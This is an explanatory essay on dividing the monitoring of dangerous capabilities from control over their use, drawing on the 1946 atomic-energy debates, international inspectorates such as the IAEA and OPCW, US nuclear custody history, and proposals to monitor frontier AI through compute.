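# Monitoring dangerous AI capabilities without controlling their use

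## What does it mean to monitor a dangerous capability without controlling its use?

Monitoring a dangerous capability means finding out who has it and what they do with it, comparing that with the rules, and reporting the result. Whoever controls its use decides what anyone may do with it. One organisation can do both jobs, but they can also be separated. An auditor, for example, examines a company's accounts but has no say over what the company buys. Researchers now propose a similar division for frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, and for the processing power behind them. One body would monitor, while companies, states or another agency would still decide what to do with the technology. The people who first examined at length whether such an arrangement can make anyone safer concluded, in 1946, that monitoring alone could not.

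### Six powers

People use the word "oversight" for at least six powers. Motoring offers an example of each.

| Power | Everyday example | Who holds it under the split |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | A traffic officer reads a car's speed off a radar gun | The monitor |
| Judging compliance | An examiner compares a car's brakes with the legal minimum | The monitor |
| Recommending | A mechanic advises the owner to replace the tyres | Sometimes the monitor |
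| Permitting or halting | A licensing office grants a driving licence or suspends it | The deciding body |
| Holding custody | A garage stores the car and its keys but may not drive it | The operator or a separate custodian |
| Operating | The driver drives | The operator |

The *monitor* observes and judges, and in some versions also makes recommendations. The *operator* is whoever runs or uses the capability, such as a company, a laboratory, a state or an armed force. The *deciding body* can permit, restrict or halt the use. The operator can also be the deciding body, as when an AI company reads a monitor's report and then decides alone whether to continue.

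The monitor's checking is usually called *verification*. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* defines it broadly as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The line between verification and the power to halt is less clear than the table suggests. If a failed brake test automatically takes a car off the road, the examiner holds a share of the power to halt. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would give a monitor similar power on a large scale. Its technical body would check that nobody uses AI hardware for forbidden work, such as very large training projects. Owners would have to switch off their hardware wherever the body judged its methods too weak to give assurance. The body would therefore hold some power to halt, which places it outside the split between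 monitoring and control.

### Why divide the powers, and why not

One reason to separate monitoring from control is conflict of interest. An organisation that promotes or uses a technology may lose money or reputation if it finds a problem, so it has a motive to look less hard. Companies that report on themselves have the same motive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that recent rules in the EU, the United States and China rely partly on self-reporting by AI developers, and says that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification.

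Rival governments also accept inspection more readily than shared ownership, because inspectors gain information about a facility but not control of it. A government that would never hand its laboratories to a body in which its adversary has a vote may still let that body's staff inspect them, and it can later withdraw its consent and keep the laboratories.

The overseer could also be a danger. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue for governing AI through its hardware, but they count the centralisation and concentration of power among the risks of this approach. An agency that knew what every laboratory was doing and could also run the most capable systems would have no equal, and perhaps no effective inspector. Separating monitoring from control over use prevents any single body from gaining both.

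Separating monitoring from control also has real drawbacks. A body that never operates a technology learns about it second-hand and may fail to recognise a new danger. Responses are slower, because the monitor has to report its findings to people who can act on them, and those people will want to deliberate. The separation can leave nobody with the duty to prevent harm. After a disaster, the monitor can point to its report, the deciding body can call the report inconclusive, and the operator can say that nobody ordered it to stop, and each may be right about its own duty.

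The balance between these considerations depends on the technology. A monitor can keep up with a field that changes slowly, and slow decision-making does little damage when a breach takes years to become dangerous. The Americans who studied atomic energy believed that neither condition held for it in 1946.

### The case against inspection, 1946

In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to study controls on atomic energy before the United Nations took up the subject. The committee appointed five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who headed the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power and development agency. The others were the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and executives from the telephone, chemical and electrical industries. They spent about seven weeks on the problem and visited the bomb project's sites at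 Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which presented their findings, became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

The consultants say they began by looking for a way to make inspection work, but they found that producing nuclear power and building a bomb share much of the same process. Suppose that nations promise not to build bombs but remain free to mine uranium, refine it and run reactors. An inspector who finds a mine or a reactor has then found nothing illegal. The inspector has to establish what the owner intends to do with the product, and the physical evidence may not show that until late in the process.

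The consultants concluded from this that an inspectorate would have to cover every stage of every path from ore to weapon, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. It would need a large and varied technical staff who knew each plant as well as its operators did. It would also have to do its own research, because inspectors can't search intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of.

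Barnard and colleagues doubted that such a staff of inspectors could exist. The work would be largely auditing and looking for bad faith, and they wrote that it offered inspectors "a motive pathetically inadequate to their immense and dreary task". One estimate was that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium, would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors, mostly foreigners with special privileges, would question people of every rank and track where scientists, and probably students, worked. Barnard and colleagues expected Americans to find this as obnoxious as anyone else would.

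The consultants called rivalry the heart of the difficulty. As long as competing nations are each allowed to carry on the dangerous activity, each has reason to suspect the others, and that suspicion is a motive for a secret programme. Inspectors do not remove that motive and may even strengthen it, since their daily presence calls the host's good faith into question. The consultants therefore concluded unanimously that agreements to outlaw atomic weapons, with inspection and similar police methods as the only control, offered no prospect of security.

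Their alternative was to take the dangerous activities away from nations. An international authority would own and develop the uranium ore and would design and run the reactors that make plutonium, while nations and private firms could do safer work under licence. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argues in its central chapter that this leaves an inspector with less to prove. If only the authority may lawfully mine uranium, a mine opened by anyone else is a violation whatever its purpose. The opening itself is a "red light", so nobody needs to wait for evidence of misuse. The arrangement was also meant to keep the authority's expertise current. An agency that built reactors and prospected for ore would stay at the front of the field and attract good scientists, while one that only policed others would soon know too little to recognise new methods of evasion.

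This is a strong argument, but its scope is easy to overstate. Barnard and colleagues rejected inspection as the *sole* safeguard over otherwise unrestricted national programmes. They called it a vital part of any system, and much of their plan aimed to make the inspector's task small enough to manage. Part of their objection can also be met without ownership, because a monitor can do its own research without running the industry, though first-rate people might not join it. The argument from rivalry is harder to answer, because better instruments and staff do not reduce the rivalry.

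### The Baruch plan

The United States delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a version of the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed a single organisation, the International Atomic Development Authority, that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, license and inspect all other atomic activities, promote peaceful uses, and lead the world in atomic research.

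International ownership of atomic plants would still not have closed the gap between finding a breach and acting on it. Baruch estimated that a country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch, but that one which seized an Authority plant on its territory might do it in twelve months, or less with secret preparation. The international plants would therefore have shortened the path for a determined violator. Even though it owned the plants, the Authority would have needed the UN Security Council to punish a violator quickly, and any of the great powers could block that punishment. Baruch told the delegates that "to delay may be to die," and demanded that no veto protect a country that broke its agreement on atomic weapons.

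The plan failed for political reasons before anyone could test it. At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals, with ten votes in favor and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Department of Energy's *International Control*, an official American history, says the Soviet Union abstained on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, and adds that Moscow was unwilling to surrender its veto. The United States offered to stop making bombs only once an adequate control system was working effectively.

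This only partly supports the idea that rivals will accept outside inspection but refuse outside ownership, because they also disagreed about the veto and about who would disarm first. Still, governments did create the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957, which inspects national nuclear programmes but leaves them in national hands. The consultants of 1946 had thought a similar arrangement hopeless on its own.

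### What there is to watch in AI

Barnard and colleagues were encouraged that nobody could make nuclear explosives on any scale without uranium, and that rich deposits of it lie in relatively few places. A monitor needs a similar ingredient, one that the dangerous activity requires and that an outsider can find and count. For AI the usual candidate is *compute*, the processing power that trains and runs AI models. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses the word to cover specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. The amount of compute that developers use to train models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

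The specialised chips are *AI chips*, processors designed for the calculations that large AI models depend on. The most common type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. A GPU suits this work because, unlike an ordinary processor, it performs many calculations at the same time, according to the *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide written for Congress and the public by the USCC, a US commission on China.

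Computing work is measured in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. Speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the two are easily confused because both are often written "FLOPS". *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the amount of work to a stock and the speed to a flow. A chip that sustains one petaFLOP per second performs 10^15 operations every second. To perform 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros), it would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years. Ten thousand such chips, working together with no loss of efficiency, would finish in under twelve days, which is why large AI projects need buildings full of chips.

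AI companies use computation both to train models and to run them. In a *training run*, a model processes a very large body of text, images or other data, and the computation gradually adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside it, called *weights*, which hold what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running it to get answers or actions is called *inference*. Much inference serves customers, but a developer can also use a model inside the company, often before anyone outside has seen it, which is called *internal deployment*. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) separates the compute that companies use for their own coding and research agents from the compute they use to serve customers, and suggests that companies probably already track such figures closely for cost control and planning.

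Why watch chips and not the models themselves? Data, algorithms and trained models are information, and people can copy and send them at almost no cost. Hardware is a physical thing. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that follow from this or add to it:

1. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it often takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power.
2. Compute is quantifiable, so an operator can report a figure and an outsider can check it.
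3. It is excludable: a supplier can keep chips from a buyer.
4. A handful of firms dominate key steps of the supply chain.

Production of the most advanced chips is highly concentrated. The USCC notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the chips. A monitor could begin counting these chips by checking the records of very few companies.

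Three of the four properties help a monitor: chips can be detected and counted, and they come from a few suppliers. The fourth, excludability, matters to a deciding body, which might want to deny chips to someone. Sastry and colleagues similarly distinguish *visibility* into AI development from the *allocation* of compute and the *enforcement* of rules. Separating monitoring from control amounts to giving the monitor visibility and leaving allocation and enforcement to others.

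The parallel with uranium breaks down because the 1946 consultants' red light depended on making possession itself illegal, whereas AI chips are ordinary commercial goods. The same chips can be used to train a more dangerous model, answer customers' questions or do safety research, and in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* these uses compete for one supply. A monitor that has counted every chip in a building therefore still has to find out what the chips are being used for, which is the old problem of purpose. How well it could do this and how much danger can arise from small amounts of compute are separate questions.

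Lawmakers have nonetheless begun to set thresholds for training compute, measured in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers may lawfully exceed this threshold, but they take on further obligations if they do. A *compute threshold* in a treaty could have stricter consequences. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, treats it as the quantity above which a violation becomes possible, so inspectors must verify all compute beyond it. According to a finding summarised in Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, which is ten times the EU threshold. The EU threshold also counts only training compute, and *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey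 of compute thresholds, found none that attaches a duty to inference. The Act does cover models deployed internally, with narrow exceptions, but nobody has yet worked out in detail what its duties require of a developer while such a model is running.

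## How do international inspectorates leave use to states?

Governments later built several inspectorates of the kind that the consultants of 1946 distrusted. Four of them cover nuclear material, chemical weapons, nuclear tests and the last stocks of smallpox virus. In all four, states or their laboratories handle operations. The arrangements differ mainly in how far inspectors may judge what they find. Some draw a formal conclusion about a country's conduct each year, while others pass on measurements and leave governments to interpret them.

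### Nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. These checks, mostly accounting and inspection, are called *safeguards*. Under its 1956 Statute, the IAEA may apply safeguards only to material or help that it has supplied, to arrangements between states at those states' request, and to any nuclear activity that a state chooses to submit. The Statute also requires the Agency to respect states' sovereign rights.

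The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, later turned these invitations into a nearly universal rule. It requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. By the IAEA's count, 191 states had safeguards agreements of some type in force on 30 June 2025.

Under such an agreement, the state or a company it licenses runs the reactors and enrichment plants. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material and sends them to the Agency, and inspectors check whether the material is where the state reported it to be. This task is narrower than the one the consultants thought hopeless, because an IAEA inspector mostly has to establish whether any material is missing, which doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. Material that a state never declared is harder to detect, so many states have accepted an Additional Protocol,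 which gives the Agency more information and access to more places.

The Agency's secretariat uses this work to draw a conclusion about each state every year. The most far-reaching is the "broader conclusion" that *all* nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. Only states with an Additional Protocol can receive it. A state with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol gets a conclusion about its declared material only. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, noted in a statement on the 2025 results that 75 states had received the broader conclusion. The Agency was still evaluating the evidence for another 63 states that had both an agreement and a protocol in force.

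The secretariat can also decline to draw a conclusion about a state. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the Agency drew conclusions for 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards that year. The other 15 still had an old type of agreement that suspends most inspections in countries with little nuclear material. The Agency had come to consider the checks it could make there too limited to support a conclusion. It did not accuse any of the 15 of wrongdoing.

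Governments decide whether a state has breached its obligations. IAEA inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who must under the Statute pass the report to the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member states. The Board decides by a simple majority of those present and voting, so abstentions do not count and no government has a veto. If the Board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to remedy the breach and reports the case to all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly.

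Under the standard safeguards agreement, the Board may also go to the Security Council when the Agency *cannot verify* that no diversion has taken place, so a state can't escape referral just by locking the inspectors out. The Agency used almost the same words about verification in a letter to Iran in January 2026, according to a report to the Board by the IAEA (2026). But the ruling against Iran had come from the Board the previous June, as four Western governments recalled in *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

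The Board can impose only mild penalties itself. It can curtail the Agency's assistance, call for the return of material and equipment that the Agency or its members supplied, and recommend that the General Conference, where all members sit, suspend the state's privileges. These penalties matter mainly to countries that rely on the Agency's help, since a country that has built its own industry would lose little. Anything stronger has to come from the Security Council or individual governments.

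The Statute of 1956 gives the Agency much more control than it exercises. Members may hand over nuclear material for the Agency to store in its depots, and the Board then determines how it is used. In projects that the Agency supports, it may approve reactor designs and require states to deposit surplus plutonium with it. These clauses retain part of the Baruch plan, since they would make the monitor a custodian of nuclear material and, to a degree, the body that decides its use. The drafters evidently saw the difficulty of combining these roles, because they instructed the inspectors to examine the Agency's own operations as well. States never built the system of depots. The Agency's best-known holding today is a modest reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, kept for members whose commercial supply fails. It spends far more effort on inspections and on promoting peaceful uses.

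### Why the large arsenals fall outside

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China qualify. They promised not to help others acquire the bomb and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline for them to give up their own weapons and does not require them to admit inspectors.

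Inspectors would therefore have no rule to apply at an American or Chinese warhead plant. Moving plutonium from a power reactor to a bomb factory would be diversion in Japan, but the treaty does not forbid it in the United States. The treaty also does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to declare their military material, so inspectors would have no accounts to check.

The five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have opened some civilian facilities to the International Atomic Energy Agency under "voluntary offer" agreements. They did so partly because industrial countries without the bomb, including West Germany and Japan, complained that inspection would burden their nuclear industries but not their competitors. Each state lists the facilities it is willing to open, and the Agency selects a few to inspect. The Agency's yearly conclusion for these states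 covers only the material in the selected facilities. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspection only of particular facilities and supplies.

This exemption probably made the treaty possible, since none of the five nuclear powers would have agreed to give up its arsenal in 1968. As a result, the best-known monitor of a dangerous technology spends most of its time in countries without nuclear weapons. A monitor of AI computing on the same terms would inspect every country except, probably, the United States and China.

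### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, requires every member, without exception, never to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons and to destroy any it has. NTI's *CWC Text Excerpts* reproduces the opening articles, which set out these duties. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague monitors compliance. It has 193 member states, according to the encyclopaedia article *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, and Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside.

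It would have been possible to hand the stockpiles to an international agency for disposal. The convention instead leaves each possessor to do the work, in the following order:

1. Within 30 days of joining, the state declares where its chemical weapons are, how many it has and of what kind, and how it plans to destroy them.
2. Inspectors visit the stores to check the declaration. From then on the state may not move the weapons except to a destruction plant.
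3. The state destroys them, sending in a detailed plan before each yearly period and an account of the results after it. Inspectors watch on site, with their own instruments.
4. When the last weapon is gone, the state certifies this within 30 days.

The state that possesses the weapons also pays to destroy them and usually pays for the inspectors who verify the destruction. The OPCW never owns a weapon or runs an incinerator. Its authority is to be present and to confirm or dispute the state's account.

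On those terms, possessors destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical agent that they had declared, and the OPCW verified the destruction. The United States finished last, on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky. The total covers only what states declared, and Syria's declaration, made when it joined in 2013, proved to have gaps that the organisation is still working on.

The convention had set a ten-year deadline, which expired in April 2007, so destruction finished sixteen years late. Member states extended the deadline to 2012, the latest date the convention allowed, and then let the remaining possessors continue under closer reporting. Inspectors could confirm each batch as the state destroyed it, but they could not make the state go faster. The delay did limited harm because the weapons were in known places under inspection. Delay would matter more for a capability that its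 owner could keep using in the meantime.

Destroying stockpiles was also the easy case for an inspector, since nobody disputes the purpose of a nerve-gas shell. The chemical industry is harder to inspect. The convention counts a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or farming, and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Relying on intention troubled the consultants of 1946, but the requirement on types and quantities gives the inspector something to measure. A factory may hold a poisonous ingredient for pesticides, but if it holds fifty times what its pesticide line could consume, the quantity is evidence of its intent. For AI chips, testing both intention and quantity may be a better guide than the ban on private uranium mines that the consultants wanted.

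When chemical weapons inspectors find something they cannot explain, the division of powers resembles the nuclear one. *Article VIII* of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets up a Conference of all members, an Executive Council of 41 members, and a Technical Secretariat, which includes the inspectors. The Secretariat first consults the state concerned, then must inform the Council of any "doubts, ambiguities or uncertainties about compliance" that the consultation did not resolve. The Council takes the matter up with the state and can ask it to correct the problem within a set time. It can also inform the other members or recommend measures to the Conference. In particularly grave and urgent cases, it brings the matter directly to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council.

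These decisions need two thirds of all the Council's members, or 28 votes. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting no, so the threshold is higher than at the IAEA, where the Board counts only the votes cast.

### Nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 forbids all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators gave the monitoring body less of a role in judging compliance than either of the previous arrangements did. They planned a worldwide network of 321 stations, with 16 laboratories to analyse samples. The network has 170 stations to detect seismic waves in the ground, 11 to monitor sound in the oceans, 60 to detect very low-pitched sound in the air, and 80 to sample the air for radioactive particles. Most of these stations and laboratories now exist. The host countries own and run the stations, which send their readings to an International Data Centre in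 Vienna.

The centre's staff process the signals, locate each event and estimate its size. They also apply standard tests to screen out events that look natural, such as deep earthquakes, and send the results and the raw data to the member states. The treaty expressly leaves it to those states to decide whether an event was a nuclear explosion. A government without its own seismologists may ask the centre for expert help in identifying a source, but under the treaty the answer counts as that government's own work.

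The reasons for this reticence are practical. The larger powers have their own sensors and intelligence, and they were unlikely to let an international office overrule their reading of an event. The centre also benefits, because a staff that accuses nobody is less likely to lose a member's trust. The arrangement mostly disadvantages smaller countries. They receive the same data as everyone else, but in a disputed case they may end up choosing between the verdicts of the great powers.

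Seismic waves can show that something exploded, but only radioactive traces prove that the explosion was nuclear, and an underground test may leak very few of them. The treaty therefore lets any member request an on-site inspection, based on the network's data or its own intelligence. An Executive Council of 51 states must decide within 96 hours, and an inspection needs at least 30 votes. The inspectors would look for evidence of whether a nuclear explosion took place and who might have caused it. The Council would then consider whether anyone had broken the treaty.

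Nobody has conducted such an inspection, because the treaty is not in force. It takes effect only when 44 named countries, all of which had nuclear reactors in the 1990s, have ratified it. After Russia withdrew its ratification in November 2023, nine ratifications were missing: those of China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States, which had signed the treaty, and those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, which had not.

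In the meantime, a Preparatory Commission provisionally runs the network and the data centre with money from the states that have signed. The sensors work and the data flow, but inspections on a suspect's territory have had to wait, because there is no Executive Council to vote on them and no state has a duty to admit them. The case shows that governments can operate a monitor for decades without agreeing on the rule it is meant to serve, provided that it can work from outside the territory it watches or with instruments the host has accepted.

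### Smallpox virus

The World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Laboratories then destroyed or transferred their samples of the virus, variola, and since the mid-1980s only two official collections have remained. One is at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the other is now at the Vector research centre near Novosibirsk, in Siberia. The United States and Russia each own their laboratory, hold the virus and carry out the research.

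The arrangement for these stocks rests on resolutions of the World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's member states, rather than on a treaty. These resolutions carry political weight but are not legally binding. In 1996 the Assembly recommended destroying both stocks in June 1999. As that date approached, it instead authorised the two laboratories to keep the virus temporarily for specific research, chiefly on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. That authorisation is still in place.

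WHO teams visit both laboratories, usually every two years, and report on whether the virus is safe from accident and theft. A WHO advisory committee also reviews what the laboratories want to do with the virus and considers whether the research is still essential. This review is partly monitoring and partly permission. A laboratory is expected to have WHO approval before it starts work with live virus, which is more than the OPCW can ask of a pesticide factory. But each government keeps legal power over its own laboratory, and if one of them ignored the committee, the WHO could do little besides publish the fact.

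The system for inspecting smallpox stocks is small enough to run on voluntary cooperation, and it depends on both host states continuing to cooperate. In January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice of its withdrawal from the WHO, which puts one of the two holders outside the organisation that inspects it. The inspections also cover only known stocks. In 2014 American government scientists found forgotten, decades-old vials of the virus in a storeroom near Washington. Inspectors had missed them because they had no reason to look there.

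### What monitoring costs

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for nuclear verification. Most of the remainder pays for administration and other work, such as nuclear safety and help with cancer treatment. For the chemical inspectorate, the members' budget decision (OPCW, 2025) provides €82.9 million for 2026, including €33.2 million for verification. That covers 210 inspections of the chemical industry in 2026, and the number rises to 241 in 2027. Through these two regular budgets, governments spend about €205 million a year on verifying nuclear and chemical commitments.

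The IAEA made nearly 3,000 verification visits in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also kept nearly 1,400 cameras running, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought over 2,800 satellite images. The verification budget works out to about €57,000 per visit, though it also pays for the cameras, the images and the analysts at headquarters.

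An opinion article, The Korea Times' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026), puts the number of inspectors at some 800, which looks high for people who travel to sites and may include the experts who support them. Even 800 is low beside the 1946 estimate of 300 for a single diffusion plant, given that the Agency covered more than 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024. Cameras and seals explain part of the difference, because they keep working after the inspector has left. The rest is because checking a state's accounts takes fewer people than supervising everything that happens in a plant. Governments also wanted small inspectorates, and the founding texts of both organisations call for staff to be kept to a minimum.

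Neither organisation can count on receiving even these sums on time. The IAEA's members kept the 2026 budget at its 2025 cash amount, without adjusting for inflation, although the secretariat says demand for its services is rising. In June 2026 the Director General warned that the Agency could pay for its operations only until mid-August. The EU complained in EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) that more than half the members had not yet paid their contributions for the year. EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* puts outstanding contributions at €124.2 million, or nearly a third of what members owed for 2025. At the OPCW, 32 states were in arrears when the members adopted the budget.

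A government can quietly weaken a monitor by paying its contributions late, which can reduce the number of inspections without any inspector being turned away. Under both founding texts, a member loses its vote once its arrears reach two full years of contributions, so a large contributor can pay many months late and still vote. The IAEA is especially exposed. According to The Korea Times, the United States and China together provide 45 per cent of its budget, and both have increasingly paid late. Both are also among the countries whose military programmes the IAEA may not inspect, and they are in effect paying mainly for inspections of other countries.

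The chemical convention avoids part of this problem by making states that possess chemical weapons pay for verifying them, but this brings in little money once the weapons are gone. The OPCW expects only about €248,000 from it in 2026. A monitor of an activity that continues indefinitely could charge the operators a standing fee, though it would then depend on the firms it inspects for funding.

### How much each monitor may conclude

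The IAEA's secretariat has the widest authority to draw conclusions, because it issues a judgement on nearly every state every year and can withhold one. The OPCW's secretariat has the next widest. Its inspectors can confirm that a declaration is accurate or that a weapon no longer exists, but under the founding text they report suspicions to the Council as unresolved doubts. OPCW members have since given the secretariat the power to name those who carried out chemical attacks, and on that one subject its authority exceeds the IAEA's. The smallpox inspectors may judge the safety of two laboratories, and their colleagues may judge the merits of research, but neither group assesses whether any other country secretly holds the virus. The test-ban data centre has the least authority, because it gives no opinion of its own on whether an event was a nuclear test.

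The order has little to do with technical quality. The test-ban network probably gives the most continuous coverage of the four, but it has the least freedom to interpret what it records.

| Rank | What the monitor watches | What the monitor may conclude | Who decides | Who operates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. IAEA | Nuclear material in peaceful use; only selected civilian facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states | Whether a state's material stayed in peaceful use, or that it cannot tell | Board of 35 states, by simple majority, then the UN Security Council | States and their companies |
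| 2. OPCW | Destruction of chemical weapons; the chemical industry | Whether declarations and destruction check out; which doubts remain | Council of 41 states, by two thirds, then the Conference of all members or the UN | States destroyed their own stockpiles; companies run the factories |
| 3. WHO, for smallpox virus | Two laboratories and their research | Whether the laboratories are safe and the research is needed | World Health Assembly, by non-binding resolution; in practice the two governments | The American and Russian laboratories |
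| 4. Test-ban data centre | Signals from possible explosions anywhere | Where, when and how large an event was, without a verdict on its nature | Each state for itself; once the treaty is in force, a Council of 51, with 30 votes needed for an inspection | States, which also own and run the monitoring stations |

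## What happens when the watcher and the user belong to one government?

International inspectors depend on the consent of the states they inspect. A monitor inside a single government is easier to set up, because a president or a legislature can order the operator to give it access. But the same authorities can later transfer the monitor's powers to the operator, let the operator restrict the monitor's access, or leave the monitor's posts empty. All three have happened in the American nuclear weapons programme.

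### Who held the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the weapons programme from the Army to a new Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, which would develop, make and keep the bombs. The armed forces would drop the bombs but did not hold any. The President could order the Commission to deliver weapons to the forces, and Harry Truman reserved the decision to use one for himself, according to *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* on the website The President and the Bomb. The President was therefore the deciding body, the Commission had custody, and the armed forces were the operator.

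Besides monitoring the weapons, the Commission built and physically held them. Its custody was still meant to check the operator, and the way it lost custody shows how an operator can take over a check on itself. The most detailed account is *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), a formerly top-secret report by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). One party to the dispute wrote it, though it quotes the other side at length.

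The Commission's first chairman was David Lilienthal, who had led the consultants of 1946. The officers who dealt with him wanted the bombs because they might need them at once, and because crews who had never handled a weapon could not be trusted to assemble one in a war. General Kenneth Nichols also wrote that if two masters control one function, confusion may keep somebody from acting. Norris Bradbury, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, replied that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain, and that the scientists who inspected them would also learn how to improve them.

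In July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defense Secretary James Forrestal formally asked for custody of the atomic stockpile. Truman refused, and in his public statement (Truman, 1948) he called control of the whole programme, including custody, "the proper function of the civil authorities". He told Forrestal privately that custody was closely tied to weapons research and that the existing arrangements were efficient.

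The Defense Department had a good answer to the point about civil authority. By law the Secretary of Defense was a civilian too, so giving him the bombs would not put generals in charge of them. The Commission's custody added a second civilian agency, one with no war plans to carry out, whose staff would have to hand over a bomb before anyone could drop it. That step guarded against hasty or unauthorised use by causing delay, which was what the armed forces objected to.

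### How the military got custody

Bombs of this period had a removable capsule of nuclear material, so the Commission could at first hand over part of a weapon and keep the rest. In 1950, after the Korean War began, Truman let the military store bombs without their capsules in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. In April 1951 he approved the first transfer of nuclear components, sending a small number to Guam. Gordon Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, learned of the request for the transfer indirectly and reached the White House after Truman had decided.

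The next year Truman agreed to a general rule. The Defense Department would hold the weapons kept overseas and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness", and the Commission would keep the rest. The rule did not limit how many weapons the department could hold for these purposes. Under Dwight Eisenhower, the military spread weapons across bases and ships, partly so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all at once.

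Eisenhower made one exception in 1955 for weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons, about forty times that of the Hiroshima bomb, which would remain in the Commission's custody wherever they were. The Commission therefore had to place civilian custodians on air bases and ships, where they depended largely on military communications for their orders. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson complained that a civilian aboard a warship, however well disguised, might reveal to an enemy what it carried. In 1956 the Commission began appointing ship commanders as its custodians, and it soon did the same at air bases. This gave custody to the officers who might use the weapons, though the Commission was supposed to keep the weapons from them.

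Eisenhower dropped the exception in 1959. By then the stockpile had grown from about 13 bombs in 1947 to more than 12,000. The *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* puts the military's share after the transfer at about 82 per cent.

The Commission used its custody of the weapons to delay deliveries once more in 1961. Days before leaving office, Eisenhower had ordered it to deliver more weapons. In February, its acting chairman told the new President, John F. Kennedy, that it would hold them back so that he could review the order. Kennedy approved the deliveries in May but excluded additional weapons for allied forces. The pause did little harm to deployments, mainly because production was already behind schedule, though military planners objected to its effect on their war plans.

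By 1966 the Commission held only about 1,800 finished weapons, some 6 per cent of the total, and stored them at Defense Department sites. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed transferring them to the department, which would save 36 posts and $293,000 a year. President Lyndon Johnson ordered this in February 1967.

The Defense Department's historians attribute the outcome mainly to readiness. With missiles in silos and submarines, decisions had to be made in minutes rather than hours, which left no time to involve a separate custodian. The weapons were also dispersed across hundreds of bases and ships, and the Commission could guard only a few depots. The military had already been doing most of the custodian's work for years. At one storage site in about 1950, the Commission had 11 people supervising roughly 500 from the armed forces, who inspected and maintained the weapons. Bradbury's argument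 about competence no longer held under those conditions, and at least one member of the Commission was already calling its custody "an empty concept".

The arrangement ended through a series of transfers. Each met a plausible military need, and a president could sign the order without a vote in Congress. A check that delays the operator is hard to keep when the operator can point to real harm from the delay and its own staff already run the check.

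### Locks in place of guards

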